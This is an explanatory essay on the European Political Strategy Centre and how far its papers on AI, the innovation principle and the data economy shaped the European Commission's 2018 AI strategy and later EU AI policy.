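# The European Political Strategy Centre and the European Commission's early AI strategy

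## What the European Political Strategy Centre was and how it worked

The European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC) was the European Commission's in-house think tank under President Jean-Claude Juncker, from November 2014 until another advisory service, IDEA, replaced it in 2019. Its head was Ann Mettler, co-founder of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The centre wrote short papers on matters that concerned the President, from migration to counter-terrorism, and in March 2018 it published one on artificial intelligence. A month later the Commission adopted its first AI strategy, which cites that paper. Whether the paper influenced the strategy is harder to establish, and depends partly on what kind of body the centre was.

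The Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states then amend and adopt. Under Juncker, it was led by a College of 28 Commissioners, one from each member state. Permanent officials worked below them in departments called Directorates-General. The President leads the College, sets its political guidelines and assigns policy fields to the Commissioners. The Commission also issues many documents that are not draft laws. A communication, for example, is a formal, non-binding document that sets out a policy or plan, often with a list of laws the Commission means to propose. The 2018 AI strategy was a communication. An EPSC paper had even less standing because it expressed only its authors' views.

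### The President's advisers

Commission Presidents had their own think tanks before Juncker. Science|Business, a Brussels news service, traced them back to 1989, when Jacques Delors created the Forward Studies Unit, a small group of officials who studied the long-term course of European integration. Romano Prodi reorganised the unit in 2000, after criticism, as the Group of Policy Advisers. José Manuel Barroso replaced that group in 2004 with the Bureau of European Policy Advisers (BEPA), and in 2010 he reorganised the bureau's work from three areas (political, economic and societal) into two (outreach and analysis). Because new Presidents kept rebuilding the service, its influence depended largely on the President in office.

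The EPSC's founding document (European Commission, 2014) is dated 1 November 2014, the day Juncker took office. It provided for six teams: economic, social affairs, sustainable development, foreign affairs, institutional, and outreach and communication. None had technology in its title. According to Agence Europe's *Ann Mettler to be new EPSC head* (2014), the centre was to take over from BEPA in January 2015. Sõnaveeb's *European Political Strategy Centre*, an entry in an Estonian term base, gives each team up to six members, or 36 people at most in an institution that employs tens of thousands.

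Paweł Świeboda had been Mettler's deputy since 1 July 2015, and Mihnea Motoc, a career diplomat who had just served as Romania's defence minister, became a second deputy in May 2017. The European Commission's press release on Motoc, *Commission appoints new Deputy Head of the European Political Strategy Centre* (2017), gives the centre's mission as "to innovate and disrupt". EU Monitor's *European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC)* sets out the formal mandate, under which the centre reported directly to the President and worked under his authority. It was to give him strategic analysis and advice on the priorities in his political guidelines of July 2014, help with both concrete initiatives and longer-term thinking, and reach out to decision-makers, other think tanks and civil society. Any Commissioner could also ask it for advice.

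Those guidelines listed ten priorities. The second was the digital single market, a programme to remove national barriers to online business. Artificial intelligence was not among the ten headings, so the centre had no standing instruction to work on it.

Direct access to the President was probably valuable under Juncker. Russack (2017), in *How is Juncker's 'last-chance Commission' faring at mid-term?*, drew on 25 interviews with people in the EU institutions and found that the Commission worked from the top down. Commissioners and their private offices, the cabinets, steered proposals from the start, whereas more proposals had begun in the Directorates-General under earlier Commissions. But Russack also found that once the Commissioners had agreed to start on a law, the Directorates-General and the cabinets followed their usual procedure. Even most of Juncker's Vice-Presidents, who were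 in charge of coordinating groups of Commissioners, had no department of their own and had to reach the experts through someone else. The EPSC was in a weaker position than the Vice-Presidents, because it could advise Juncker as he set the direction but had no formal place in the drafting under its mandate.

### Notes and hearings

The centre's best-known product was the strategic note, a short analysis of a single topic. The centre promised on its website to publish one every other week, on subjects chosen by the President, but it did not keep up that pace. European Sources Online's *European Political Strategy Centre* lists nine notes, numbers 6 to 14, in the nine months from 30 September 2015 to 30 June 2016, with none between Christmas and early April.

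The subjects of the notes followed the President's calendar. A note on climate strategy came out on 25 November 2015, just before the Paris climate conference. Another, on the EU treaty clause that obliges member states to help one another against armed attack, appeared in December 2015, a month after France had invoked it for the first time. Other notes in the series dealt with Africa, the single market for services, the Commission's investment fund and the future of work. This timing makes the notes' influence hard to judge. If the President picks a subject because a decision on it is near, a decision will probably follow the paper even if nobody reads it.

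The centre's other main product was the expert hearing, where it brought in outside specialists on a subject such as strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to act without depending on others. The mandate covered hearings only in general terms, as outreach. In 2015, in response to a complaint about Mettler, the Commission promised to publish the agenda, speakers and main outcomes of every event the centre held with outsiders.

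### Ann Mettler and the dispute over her appointment

Juncker appointed Mettler on 1 December 2014. She was 43, a Swedish citizen, with degrees in political science and in European law and economics from universities in New Mexico and Bonn. Early in her career she worked for the Governmental Affairs Committee of the US Senate, an advisory firm in Washington and the foreign policy division of the Commission. She then joined the World Economic Forum, where she became Director for Europe. Sources differ on the dates of that job. A summary of the press release from the European Commission (2014) gives 1997 to 2000, but it gives the same years for the Washington jobs, which looks like a slip. EEB's *Ann Mettler* (2016), a speaker's biography from a conference of environmental groups, gives 2000 to 2003, which fits with her co-founding the Lisbon Council in 2003. She ran the Council for eleven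 years. According to ScienceGuide's *Sleutelpost voor Ann Mettler*, she presented a plan for reorganising the incoming Commission shortly before her appointment.

As head of the EPSC, Mettler held the rank of Director-General, the same as the top official of a Commission department, according to The Conference Board's *Ann Mettler*. The same biography lists the centre as "Best New Think Tank" in an international index in 2016, and among the index's top ten government-affiliated think tanks from 2017 to 2019. The rankings are evidence of a good reputation, but not of whether Commissioners acted on the centre's papers.

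Before taking the post, she set out her views on digital policy in *Plan I(nnovation) for Europe* (2013), a Lisbon Council report she co-wrote. She and her co-authors wanted a single market in which digital businesses could thrive, and recommended harmonising national rules and creating a "new, low regulation corporate structure for EU digital businesses". These passages are taken from a critic who chose them to make a point about her closeness to industry, so they may not be a fair sample of the report. But they point clearly enough towards fewer national rules and lighter regulation of digital firms, with growth as the aim.

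In 2015 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, published *Appointment of head of Commission's 'think-tank' highlights inadequate conflict of interest assessment*, which attacked the way the Commission had vetted her. The Lisbon Council had a budget of a little over €1 million in 2013, including a grant of about €200,000 from an EU agency. The other funders were Denmark's representation to the EU and nine companies, among them Google, IBM, HP, Oracle, Philips, Telefónica and Accenture. People from Accenture, Philips and IBM also sat on the Lisbon Council's advisory board.

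The group's second complaint was about the form that new Commission staff fill in. It asks candidates whether, in their own opinion, they have a personal interest, "in particular a family or financial interest", that could impair their independence. The form has no question about previous employers, funders or professional networks, so a candidate could answer it honestly and leave out everything the group was worried about.

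The Commission refused to release the assessment, saying it contained personal data. It replied that it had found no current conflict of interest and was "ring-fencing" the situation to avoid even the appearance of one. Catherine Day, its Secretary-General, added that Mettler had given up her seat as vice-chair of a World Economic Forum council on Europe and would take no part in tenders connected with the Lisbon Council. Day also said the centre would publish its events with outside parties, but she saw no reason to exclude any particular organisation from its outreach work.

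The critics had the stronger case on procedure, because the ban on tenders dealt with money and the centre's business was advice. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at Mettler's register of meetings, it found that she had already met a member of the Lisbon Council's advisory board, as well as representatives of an American technology think tank where she had been an affiliated expert. But the group did not show that any donor had shaped a paper or a piece of advice. It stressed the overlap between the Lisbon Council's agenda and Juncker's plans for the digital economy, but Juncker had published his priorities in July 2014, more than four months before he appointed her. He probably chose someone who already agreed with him, and the Commission more or less admitted this when it named her expertise in digital policy and innovation as a reason for the choice. A paper from the centre and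 a Commission decision may therefore agree because both started from the same views.

### The White Paper and the State of the Union speeches

If the centre contributed to any large European Commission text, it was probably the *White Paper on the Future of Europe* (2017), because the centre specialised in long-range scenarios for the President. Juncker presented the paper on 1 March 2017, after Britain had voted to leave the EU. It set out five scenarios for what the remaining 27 members might look like by 2025.

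There is little evidence that the centre contributed to the White Paper. It published *The European story: 60 years of shared progress* on the same day, so it presumably knew the White Paper was coming. In April Mettler (2017) wrote an article about the White Paper for the website openDemocracy, but in a personal capacity. The charts in the White Paper's chapter on the forces that will shape Europe are credited to the International Monetary Fund, Eurostat, the research institute RAND Europe and others, with one credited to the Commission in general and none to the EPSC. Russack's account of how the Commission produced the text does not give the centre a role either. The centre may still have contributed behind the scenes without leaving a public trace.

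There is slightly more evidence of the centre's involvement in one of the follow-up papers. The Commission issued five "reflection papers" in the months after the White Paper. When it announced Motoc's appointment as the centre's deputy head, it said that he would arrive on 16 May 2017, in time to contribute to the one on defence. This shows that the Commission intended him to work on the paper, but not that he did, and he had only a few weeks before it came out in June. Two Vice-Presidents, Jyrki Katainen and Federica Mogherini, led the work on it, and Russack found that the lead authors had the final say on these papers.

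The State of the Union speech is a better test, because the centre wrote about it explicitly. The President gives the speech to the European Parliament each September and uses it to announce the Commission's programme and legislative plans for the coming year. In *Two Visions, One Direction* (2017), the centre compared Juncker's speech of 13 September 2017 with the one that the French President, Emmanuel Macron, gave two weeks later. It calculated that the Commission had already proposed or planned about 80% of what Macron was asking for. When Macron called for a new agency to fund breakthrough research in fields such as artificial intelligence, the centre responded by listing the EU funding bodies that already existed. The paper was competent work on Juncker's behalf, but it came after his speech and cannot have shaped it.

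In 2018, the centre published *Our Destiny in Our Hands* as "food for thought" for Juncker's upcoming State of the Union speech, with a disclaimer that it did not seek to pre-empt the final text. *Our Destiny in Our Hands* argued that member states could protect their national sovereignty only by pooling some of it in a "European sovereignty". Juncker gave the speech on 12 September 2018 (European Sources Online, *State of the Union 2018*, 2018). The authorised version is titled "The Hour of European Sovereignty" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2018*, 2018).

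The paper may have influenced Juncker's speech, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, it refers to the Swedish election of 9 September as recent, so unless that line was a late addition, the paper was finished no more than three days before Juncker spoke. He must have had most of his speech by then. Second, the ideas were already in circulation. Macron had called for "a sovereign, more united and democratic Europe" a year earlier, as the centre itself had recorded in *Two Visions, One Direction*. The paper's main proposal on foreign policy was to let governments decide on sanctions and human rights by majority vote instead of unanimity. Juncker had asked for more majority voting in 2017, though not specifically for those subjects. I can't tell who borrowed from whom, and quite possibly the President's office and the centre worked on both texts together.

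### Three checks of influence

Advice given in a meeting leaves no record, so any judgement of the centre's influence has to rest on what it and the Commission published. Three questions can be put to each paper:

- Did it come out before the decision?
- Does the decision cite it?
- Do its wording or its proposals reappear in the decision?

A paper's date can rule out influence, as it does for *Two Visions, One Direction*, but cannot prove it. A citation is better evidence because it shows that someone involved in the drafting knew the paper. The European Commission's *Europe in May 2019* (2019), a communication on the Union's future, cites an EPSC paper on industrial policy dated 18 March 2019. But officials also cite papers to support decisions they have already made, so a citation alone doesn't show whether the paper influenced them.

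Shared wording is the most telling of the three, but also the easiest to read too much into. The centre published a note called *Towards a 'Security Union'* in April 2016, and the Commission got a Commissioner for the Security Union that September. But a phrase can circulate inside an institution for months before anyone publishes it. A match counts for much more when the proposal is specific and nobody else was making it at the time.

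## The 2018 note on artificial intelligence and the Commission's AI strategy

The centre's note on artificial intelligence is a good test of its influence because the Commission's own AI strategy followed soon after. The note, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence: Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines*, came out in late March 2018. On 28 March the Dutch research institute Delft Design for Values announced, in *The Age of AI; Towards a European Strategy for Human-Centric Machines* (2018), that the centre had "just published" it. Virginia Dignum, a member of the institute's board, had taken part in a high-level hearing linked to the note. The hearing does not seem to have a public transcript, so it is unclear what Dignum and the other experts said, or whether the centre used any of it.

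### What the centre argued

According to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' summary of the note, the centre began with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died earlier that month. Hawking had thought that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. The centre agreed that outcomes could vary widely. AI might help with climate change, poverty and disease, but people acting in bad faith could use it to cause totalitarianism and war, and Hawking had feared for the survival of humankind. The centre wanted Europe to deploy AI quickly in business and public administration, invest in research, and compete with the United States and China. It also wanted Europe to build global rules for the technology based on European values.

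The rest of the argument came under four headings. In the section on an enabling environment, the centre attributed recent progress in AI to more computing power, better algorithms and much more data, and called for action on all three. The section on talent covered the shortage of AI specialists and the jobs that AI would probably automate. The centre recommended moving workers towards "interactive, cognitive and non-routine occupations", with social safety nets for those who lost out.

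The section on a human-centric approach was mostly about power. The centre worried that AI, which was becoming part of the infrastructure of the economy and society, would magnify existing inequalities. It recommended high and transparent quality standards, including global ones, and continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. It also wanted governments to update competition policy.

The note's argument about privacy appears under the heading on Europe's competitive advantage. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data, and with more data they can usually find subtler ones. But under the principle of data minimisation in European law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The centre conceded that this could look like a disadvantage against China, where personal data flows more freely, but it expected the disadvantage to be temporary. It argued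 that in the long run digital prosperity would have to go together with the well-being of citizens, and that Europe could gain an edge there.

The short-term half of this argument is easier to accept than the long-term half. Strict privacy rules become an advantage only if customers prefer products that respect their privacy, even over products that work better because their makers had more data. European companies also have to stay in business until that preference increases their sales, while rivals with more users keep collecting more data. If the centre's call for global rules led other countries to adopt Europe's standards, the handicap would shrink, but so would the advantage, and European companies would be left with little more than a head start in following the rules.

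### The strategy of April 2018

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy adopted on 25 April, has three aims:

- to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity and the use of AI across the economy
- to prepare for the social and economic changes that AI will bring
- to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework, based on the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights

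The Commission based its case for the first aim on Europe's lower private investment in AI, which came to about €2.4–3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission promised to raise its own research spending on AI by about 70%, to around €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, and expected this to bring in another €2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry. It also set a target for total public and private investment across the EU of at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

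The 2020 target was less ambitious than it looks. The Commission estimated that public and private investment in AI research and development was €4–5 billion in 2017. Three more years at that rate would have totalled €12–15 billion. The Commission's own €1.5 billion was less than a tenth of the target, and it could not make governments or companies supply the rest.

The Commission looked mainly to data that raises fewer privacy problems. It proposed new rules on reusing public-sector information, such as traffic and weather data, and issued guidance on sharing industrial data. It also planned a support centre for data sharing and, after 2020, research into training AI on less data. These measures responded to the handicap the centre had described, although the Commission never called privacy law a handicap.

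For the second aim, the Commission planned retraining schemes for workers whose jobs were at risk of automation, traineeships in advanced digital skills, and reports on AI's effects on jobs and education. For the third, it promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and guidance on product liability by mid-2019. It undertook to monitor developments and review existing rules if necessary, but did not propose a law on AI. In a footnote, it committed to applying the innovation principle, on which the centre had also written a note, to any new rules.

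Much of the follow-up depended on national governments. The Commission encouraged every member state to have its own AI strategy, and in December 2018 it set a deadline of mid-2019. At least eight member states missed it, according to the Egmont Institute (2019), a Brussels think tank.

### Comparing the two texts

The note came out before the strategy and could have influenced it, but the Commission had settled the strategy's main lines before the note was published. In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, had asked the Commission for "a European approach to artificial intelligence", with a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. This request already combined competitiveness with ethics.

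By early March 2018 the Commission had announced that its AI initiative would follow in April. The press release, republished as WiredGov's *Artificial intelligence*, probably dates from 9 March, because it quotes a Commissioner on "today's statement" by the Commission's ethics advisers, who issued their statement on AI that day. The Commission was already recruiting an expert group to draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, covering fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. The strategy a few weeks later listed nearly the same topics.

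On 22 March, Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) reported that the document would cover three areas of work, including industrial capacity and ethical and legal questions, which match two of the strategy's three aims. The centre was probably still editing its note in mid-March, since the summary refers to "the late Stephen Hawking", who died on 14 March. It could have shown colleagues a draft or advised Juncker in person before then, but the published note came too late to explain why the Commission wrote a strategy or chose its structure.

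The citation is also weak evidence. It appears in footnote 12, which begins "See also" and is attached to a sentence saying that developed economies have approached AI differently, in line with their own political, economic, cultural and social systems. The Commission was recommending the note as further reading on other countries, and did not cite it in support of any spending decision, any measure on skills, or the plan for ethics guidelines.

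The best evidence that the note influenced the strategy is one sentence about privacy. The centre argued that prosperity and well-being must go together in the long run, and concluded, "This is where Europe can create a competitive edge for itself." In the strategy, the Commission described the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's new privacy law, as a major step towards the trust that people and companies need in the long term, and continued, "This is where the EU's sustainable approach to technologies creates a competitive edge".

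The two sentences open in the same way, and both present privacy protection as a long-term economic advantage. Although the phrase "competitive edge" is common, the resemblance is probably more than coincidence. Someone drafting the strategy may have had the note at hand, or the centre may have seen a draft of the strategy. The Commission made the claim more confidently. The centre wrote that Europe "can create" an edge and admitted the short-term cost, whereas the Commission described the edge as already existing and did not mention the cost.

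The Commission and the centre also both attributed the rise of AI to computing power, data and algorithms, but this resemblance is less telling because the explanation was standard at the time. Andrus Ansip, the Vice-President for the digital single market, had already named data, supercomputers and investment as essentials in the March press release.

The Commission left the most distinctive parts of the note out of its strategy, which contains neither the Hawking quotation nor any warning about human survival. The risks it names are safety, liability, criminal use, bias and discrimination, all of which lawyers and regulators already knew how to handle. The Commission may have avoided talk of extinction because it was trying to persuade companies to adopt AI and governments to pay for it. It also left out the proposal in the note's summary to update competition policy. The strategy mentions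 fair competition only in a footnote on technical standards, and its passage on inequality covers workers, regions and industries but not the power of those who control the technology.

### The origins of "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI

The centre put "human-centric" in the title of its note, and the term later became a label for the EU's whole approach to AI. It is hard to credit the centre with this, because the idea was older and the Commission's strategy hardly used the term.

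In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU policymaking, called for a "human in command" approach to AI. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, meant that machines should remain machines and people should always keep control of them. She meant not only technical control but also that people should decide whether, when and how to use AI in daily life, including whether to leave decisions about care or medical treatment to it. The committee also wanted a pan-European code of ethics, and suggested that a European certificate or label for AI could give the EU a competitive advantage. So it had connected ethics to competitiveness well before the centre published its note. The Commission mentioned the committee's opinion in the main text of the strategy, giving it more prominence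 than the note.

"Human-centric" appears once in the strategy, in the passage on retraining. There the European Commission described investing in people whose jobs were changing as a cornerstone of "a human-centric, inclusive approach to AI". A footnote on research funding similarly refers to "responsible AI" that puts the human at the centre. The Commission often wrote about trust but did not use the word "trustworthy".

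The words "human-centric" and "trustworthy" became prominent later in 2018. The Commission appointed 52 experts to its High-Level Expert Group on AI after an open selection that spring. One of them, the labour researcher Sabine Köszegi, described the task as laying the foundations for "a human-centric, trustworthy AI in Europe" that would also strengthen competitiveness. The group published draft ethics guidelines in December.

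Other parts of the Commission were using similar language by then. On 4 December the Joint Research Centre, its science service, launched a report on AI. The European Commission (2018) presented the report as an argument for "AI for society", which it called human-centred, ethical and secure and contrasted with "AI for profit" and "AI for control". Three days later the European Commission published its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the joint plan with member states that the strategy had promised. The Commission now wanted Europe to lead the world in cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI while "promoting a human-centric approach in the global context". It had used the phrase in April to describe retraining, but now used it to describe Europe's position in the world. The plan also called for investment in "trustworthy" AI, using that word alongside "trusted".

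The expert group gave "trustworthy" a firmer meaning. It received more than 500 comments on its draft guidelines, according to SwissCore's *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and published the final version in April 2019. The guidelines defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out the requirements a system must meet to qualify. The group therefore deserves much more credit than the centre for this half of the slogan.

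Once the slogan was established, the Commission applied it retroactively to the 2018 strategy. Von Essen and Ossewaarde (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and European identity*, quote a communication from April 2019 in which the Commission credited the strategy and the coordinated plan with making trust a prerequisite for a human-centric approach. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) went further, stating that the Commission had pursued a "two-pronged policy" since the 2018 strategy of making the EU a world-class hub for AI and ensuring that AI was "human-centric and trustworthy". But the strategy had three aims rather than two, and the vocabulary came later, although the third aim covers much of what the Commission came to mean by "human-centric" and "trustworthy".

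The slogan now appears in Article 1 of the AI Act, which lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. The Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, became law in 2024, but an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Briganti Dini's *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* describes the thousands of amendments and heavy corporate lobbying between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the Parliament's approval in March 2024. So many people worked on the text that it would be very hard to trace it back to a think-tank note from 2018.

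Scholars disagree about the slogan's value. Von Essen and Ossewaarde analysed nine Commission strategy documents, 71 speeches and 67 press releases from April 2018 to May 2021. They found that the Commission constantly repeated "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but did not tie these words to specific European values or explain what made them European. It mostly justified its version of AI by the expected benefits, such as prosperity and better health care. They also quote two ethicists from the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh and Thomas Metzinger, who complained in 2020 that ethics seemed to have "lost all importance for the Commission".

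Coletti, Ducci and Moro take a more favourable view in *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*. They studied 20 official documents from 2018 onwards and concluded that the EU had become a leading promoter of norms for AI and had centred this effort on its human-centric and trustworthy vision. They chose not to examine how EU institutions put this vision into practice, so their findings are about the EU's ambitions and how it presents itself. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni also sees a commitment to human-centric AI in the Act, and places it beside a second motive, reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

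Von Essen and Ossewaarde's criticism applies better to "human-centric" than to "trustworthy". Since 2019, developers have been able to check a system against the expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, although some are loosely worded. There is no comparable list for "human-centric", which the Commission has used to refer to retraining workers, human well-being and Europe's place in the competition with America and China.

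## Papers on data, innovation and strategic autonomy

In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission relied more heavily on a second EPSC paper than on the note about AI. In footnote 56, it promised to apply the innovation principle to any new rules on AI and described the principle as a set of tools and guidelines for keeping all its initiatives friendly to innovation. Its only reference for the principle was a link to a paper on the centre's website, *Towards an Innovation Principle Endorsed by Better Regulation*, published on 30 June 2016.

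### The innovation principle

Christian Calliess, a Berlin law professor on leave to serve as the centre's legal adviser, wrote the paper. The EU treaties do not mention an innovation principle. In a slightly revised version of the paper, *Towards a European Innovation Principle Endorsed by Better Regulation*, Calliess (2020) inferred one from the treaty articles on research and industry and from rights in the EU Charter, such as the freedom of science and the right to property. Under those rights, people and companies don't have to justify trying something new. A public authority that wants to restrict them must show that its measure suits the aim, that no equally effective measure would restrict them less, and that the measure strikes a fair balance. This test is familiar, but Calliess added a duty for lawmakers to make innovation easier when they design policy.

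Most of this happens during the impact assessment, the study that the Commission carries out before it proposes a measure with significant economic, environmental or social effects. Officials already had to identify effects on innovation in these studies, but Calliess wanted them to do it systematically and to check again once the law was in force. He also listed drafting techniques. A law can set a target and let companies choose how to reach it, expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, or permit trials that the ordinary rules would forbid, as France, Finland and the Netherlands did for self-driving cars in 2015.

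He gave examples of regulation both hindering and encouraging innovation. Manufacturers of LED street lights had to wait more than two years while the EU changed rules written for older lamps, and a United Nations regulation allowed automated steering only up to 10 km/h. But EU limits on carbon dioxide from cars and vans had led manufacturers to spend more on research, and the common GSM standard for mobile phones had given Europe an early lead over the United States.

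The innovation principle came from industry. Members of the European Risk Forum devised it, and the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014) reported that the heads of 12 companies, including the chemicals group BASF, had asked the EU to adopt it formally. The article called the Risk Forum an expert-led, not-for-profit think tank, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) called it a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel corporations. The campaign group obtained Commission documents under freedom-of-information rules and concluded that these industries wanted to weaken EU law on chemicals. Its *‘Innovation principle’* also listed laws on pesticides, novel foods, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology as targets.

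Critics of the innovation principle mainly feared that it would weaken the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a plausible danger before the science is certain. In Sciences Citoyennes' *Last chance to safeguard citizens protections by removing Innovation Principle* (2019), a group of NGOs called the two principles incompatible and pointed out that precaution could have prevented serious harm from asbestos. They wanted the innovation principle removed from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Greens/EFA's *The innovation principle is a regulatory trojan horse from the industry* made a similar case, adding that precaution steers innovation towards safer products rather than stopping it. The subtitle of *Towards an innovation principle* (2018), by the legal scholars Garnett, Van Calster and Reins, raised the possibility of "an industry trump".

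Supporters replied that the innovation and precautionary principles could coexist. Leonard (2016), in *The innovation principle*, presented the innovation principle as a way to discuss lighter regulation without giving up protection for health and the environment. Calliess argued that precaution gives regulators a procedure for handling the risks of a new technology, and that innovators need this procedure too. He would allow less flexibility where health, consumers or the environment were at stake, and more in purely technical matters. He also warned that using the innovation principle only to cut industry's costs could lead to less regulation instead of better regulation.

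Calliess answered the critics well, but only for his own version of the principle, which included a balancing test. The Commission linked to his paper in footnote 56 but left out the test. More than three years after he wrote, the think tank CEPS (2019) was still urging the Commission to state officially that the principle was neither deregulatory nor incompatible with precaution. *A British Innovation Principle* (2021), from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, made a different criticism, that the EU had mixed general support for innovation with industrial policy, in which governments try to pick the technologies of the future.

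The paper does better on the three checks than the note on AI. It came out almost two years before the strategy, and the Commission cited it to explain a commitment. But the centre contributed a legal argument for a principle that companies had launched and governments had already endorsed. Officials from the member states had discussed innovation-friendly regulation in February 2016, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion note on Future Proof Regulation* (2016). On 26 May, five weeks before the paper appeared, ministers agreed in the Council's conclusions that the principle "should be applied" whenever the EU develops or updates its policies. Agence Europe's *Innovation as guiding principle for EU work is causing concern* (2016) reported that trade unions were uneasy about the decision.

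The innovation principle has lasted longer than the centre. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the state of play of the innovation principle*, report that it appears in Tool #22 of the Commission's guidance for officials who draft laws. Their case studies (CEPS, 2026) include the Net Zero Industry Act and a package of defence legislation.

### *Opportunity Now* and the European Innovation Council

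Five days after Calliess's paper, the centre published *Opportunity Now: Europe's Mission to Innovate* (2016), a much broader review by Robert Madelin, Juncker's senior adviser for innovation. Madelin thought governments treated innovation as a pipeline, with research going in at one end and products coming out at the other. He preferred to call it a "muddy pond", rich but hard to see into. Companies spent only 17% of their innovation budgets on research and development and the rest on things such as design, software, skills and marketing, so more money for research would not be enough.

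Madelin wanted the EU to concentrate on people, places and public administration. Between 15% and 25% of adults in EU countries lacked functional numeracy, against 5% in South Korea. He also thought the quickest gains would come from spreading existing technology to firms that lacked it. Ireland had offered small firms up to €2,500 each to get online, and within a year 60% of them had exported for the first time and turnover had risen by 20%. However, Madelin did not compare them with firms that received nothing, and the firms that applied were probably the keenest to grow.

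He looked to wealthy households for risk capital. Three million people in the EU each held more than €1 million in assets other than property. He calculated that if a tenth of them put a tenth of that money into risky new ventures, they would supply €30 billion.

On regulation, Madelin proposed giving innovators the benefit of the doubt if they accepted norms of openness and responsibility, and he cited Calliess's paper as evidence that such a deal would be constitutional. He also recommended regulatory sandboxes, especially for financial technology. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision before asking for approval. The employers' federation BusinessEurope welcomed the review the day it came out, and its *Innovation policy* singled out the review's support for the innovation principle.

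Artificial intelligence hardly featured, although the Commission had a strategy for it less than two years later. Madelin expected AI and robotics to have a big effect on work, without saying when, and he mentioned research into AI's social effects. But he wanted Europe to place its boldest bets on four other breakthrough technologies: genomics, the brain, distributed ledgers (the technology behind Bitcoin) and quantum technology.

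Carlos Moedas, the Commissioner for research, had already called for a European Innovation Council in June 2015, and Madelin described the proposal as "widely discussed". Madelin argued that the council should bring in everyone with a stake in innovation, because established companies and institutions already had plenty of access to EU policymaking. The Commission started a pilot in 2017 and the full council in 2021, mainly to fund start-ups and high-risk research. This followed Moedas's proposal, and the open forum that Madelin wanted became at most a minor part of the council.

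Sandboxes have fared better. The AI Act provides for them, and the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes plans for a European Innovation Act that would give them a standard legal definition. Madelin was an early advocate inside the Commission, but he listed sandboxes among many other proposals and did not connect them with AI. He also said that the review was not an action plan. It contained so many proposals that some were bound to match later policy.

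### The data economy

On 10 January 2017 the Commission adopted a communication on the data economy, and the next day the centre published a note on the same subject. Both dealt mainly with data that does not identify a person, such as readings from factory machines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from May 2018, covers only personal data.

The European Political Strategy Centre's *Enter the Data Economy* (2017) argued that Europe had been slow to develop its data economy. Only one European company in five made high or very high use of digital technology in 2015, and more than half of the data centres in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were in the United States. The paper also explained why markets alone would not solve the problem. Many users can exploit the same data without using it up, but the company that collects it considers only its own profit,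 not what others, such as hospitals, might learn from it. Firms therefore analyse less data than would be best for society. Large firms also tend to get larger, because a service with more users gathers more data and improves faster.

The centre and the Commission agreed most closely on free movement of data. Some governments required companies to store data within their borders, which the centre said could raise costs by up to 120%. It called for a "fifth freedom" for data, alongside the EU's free movement of goods, services, people and capital. The Commission's *Building a European Data Economy* (2017) set out an equivalent "principle of free movement of data within the EU", under which governments would have to justify any restriction on where companies keep data. The Commission estimated that removing the restrictions could add up to €8 billion a year to EU output.

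The centre had firmer opinions on the questions that the Commission was opening for public consultation:

- **Ownership.** Giving the owner of a car or machine property rights over its data might look fair, but a single user's data is worth very little until someone combines it with other people's. The centre thought wider access more promising, with payment to cover the cost of sharing.
- **Portability.** Users should be able to move their data between services. The centre made an exception for cases such as a seller's ratings on a shopping site, because a site has less reason to build a good rating system if sellers can take the results to a rival.
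- **Liability.** Whoever can most easily foresee and manage a risk should pay for the damage. For self-driving cars, the centre suggested that this could mean the producer bearing absolute responsibility.

The centre also proposed targets for the data market to grow from 1.87% of GDP in 2015 to at least 5% by 2025, and for the share of companies making intensive use of data to reach 30%. The Commission started from the same 1.87% but forecast 3.17% by 2020 instead of setting a target. The centre's other proposals included special state-aid rules for data analytics, a European data analysis agency, and a chief digital officer in every Directorate-General.

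The dates of the two documents provide almost no evidence of influence. Both must have existed in draft for some time, and the centre may have advised on the communication, borrowed from it, or written its note to support the launch. The note did not cite the communication, although it cited the Commission's papers on data from 2014 and 2015. Both documents called for the free movement of data, but the Commission had already promised to tackle restrictions on data in its digital single market strategy of May 2015, and by April 2018 it had proposed a regulation on the subject.

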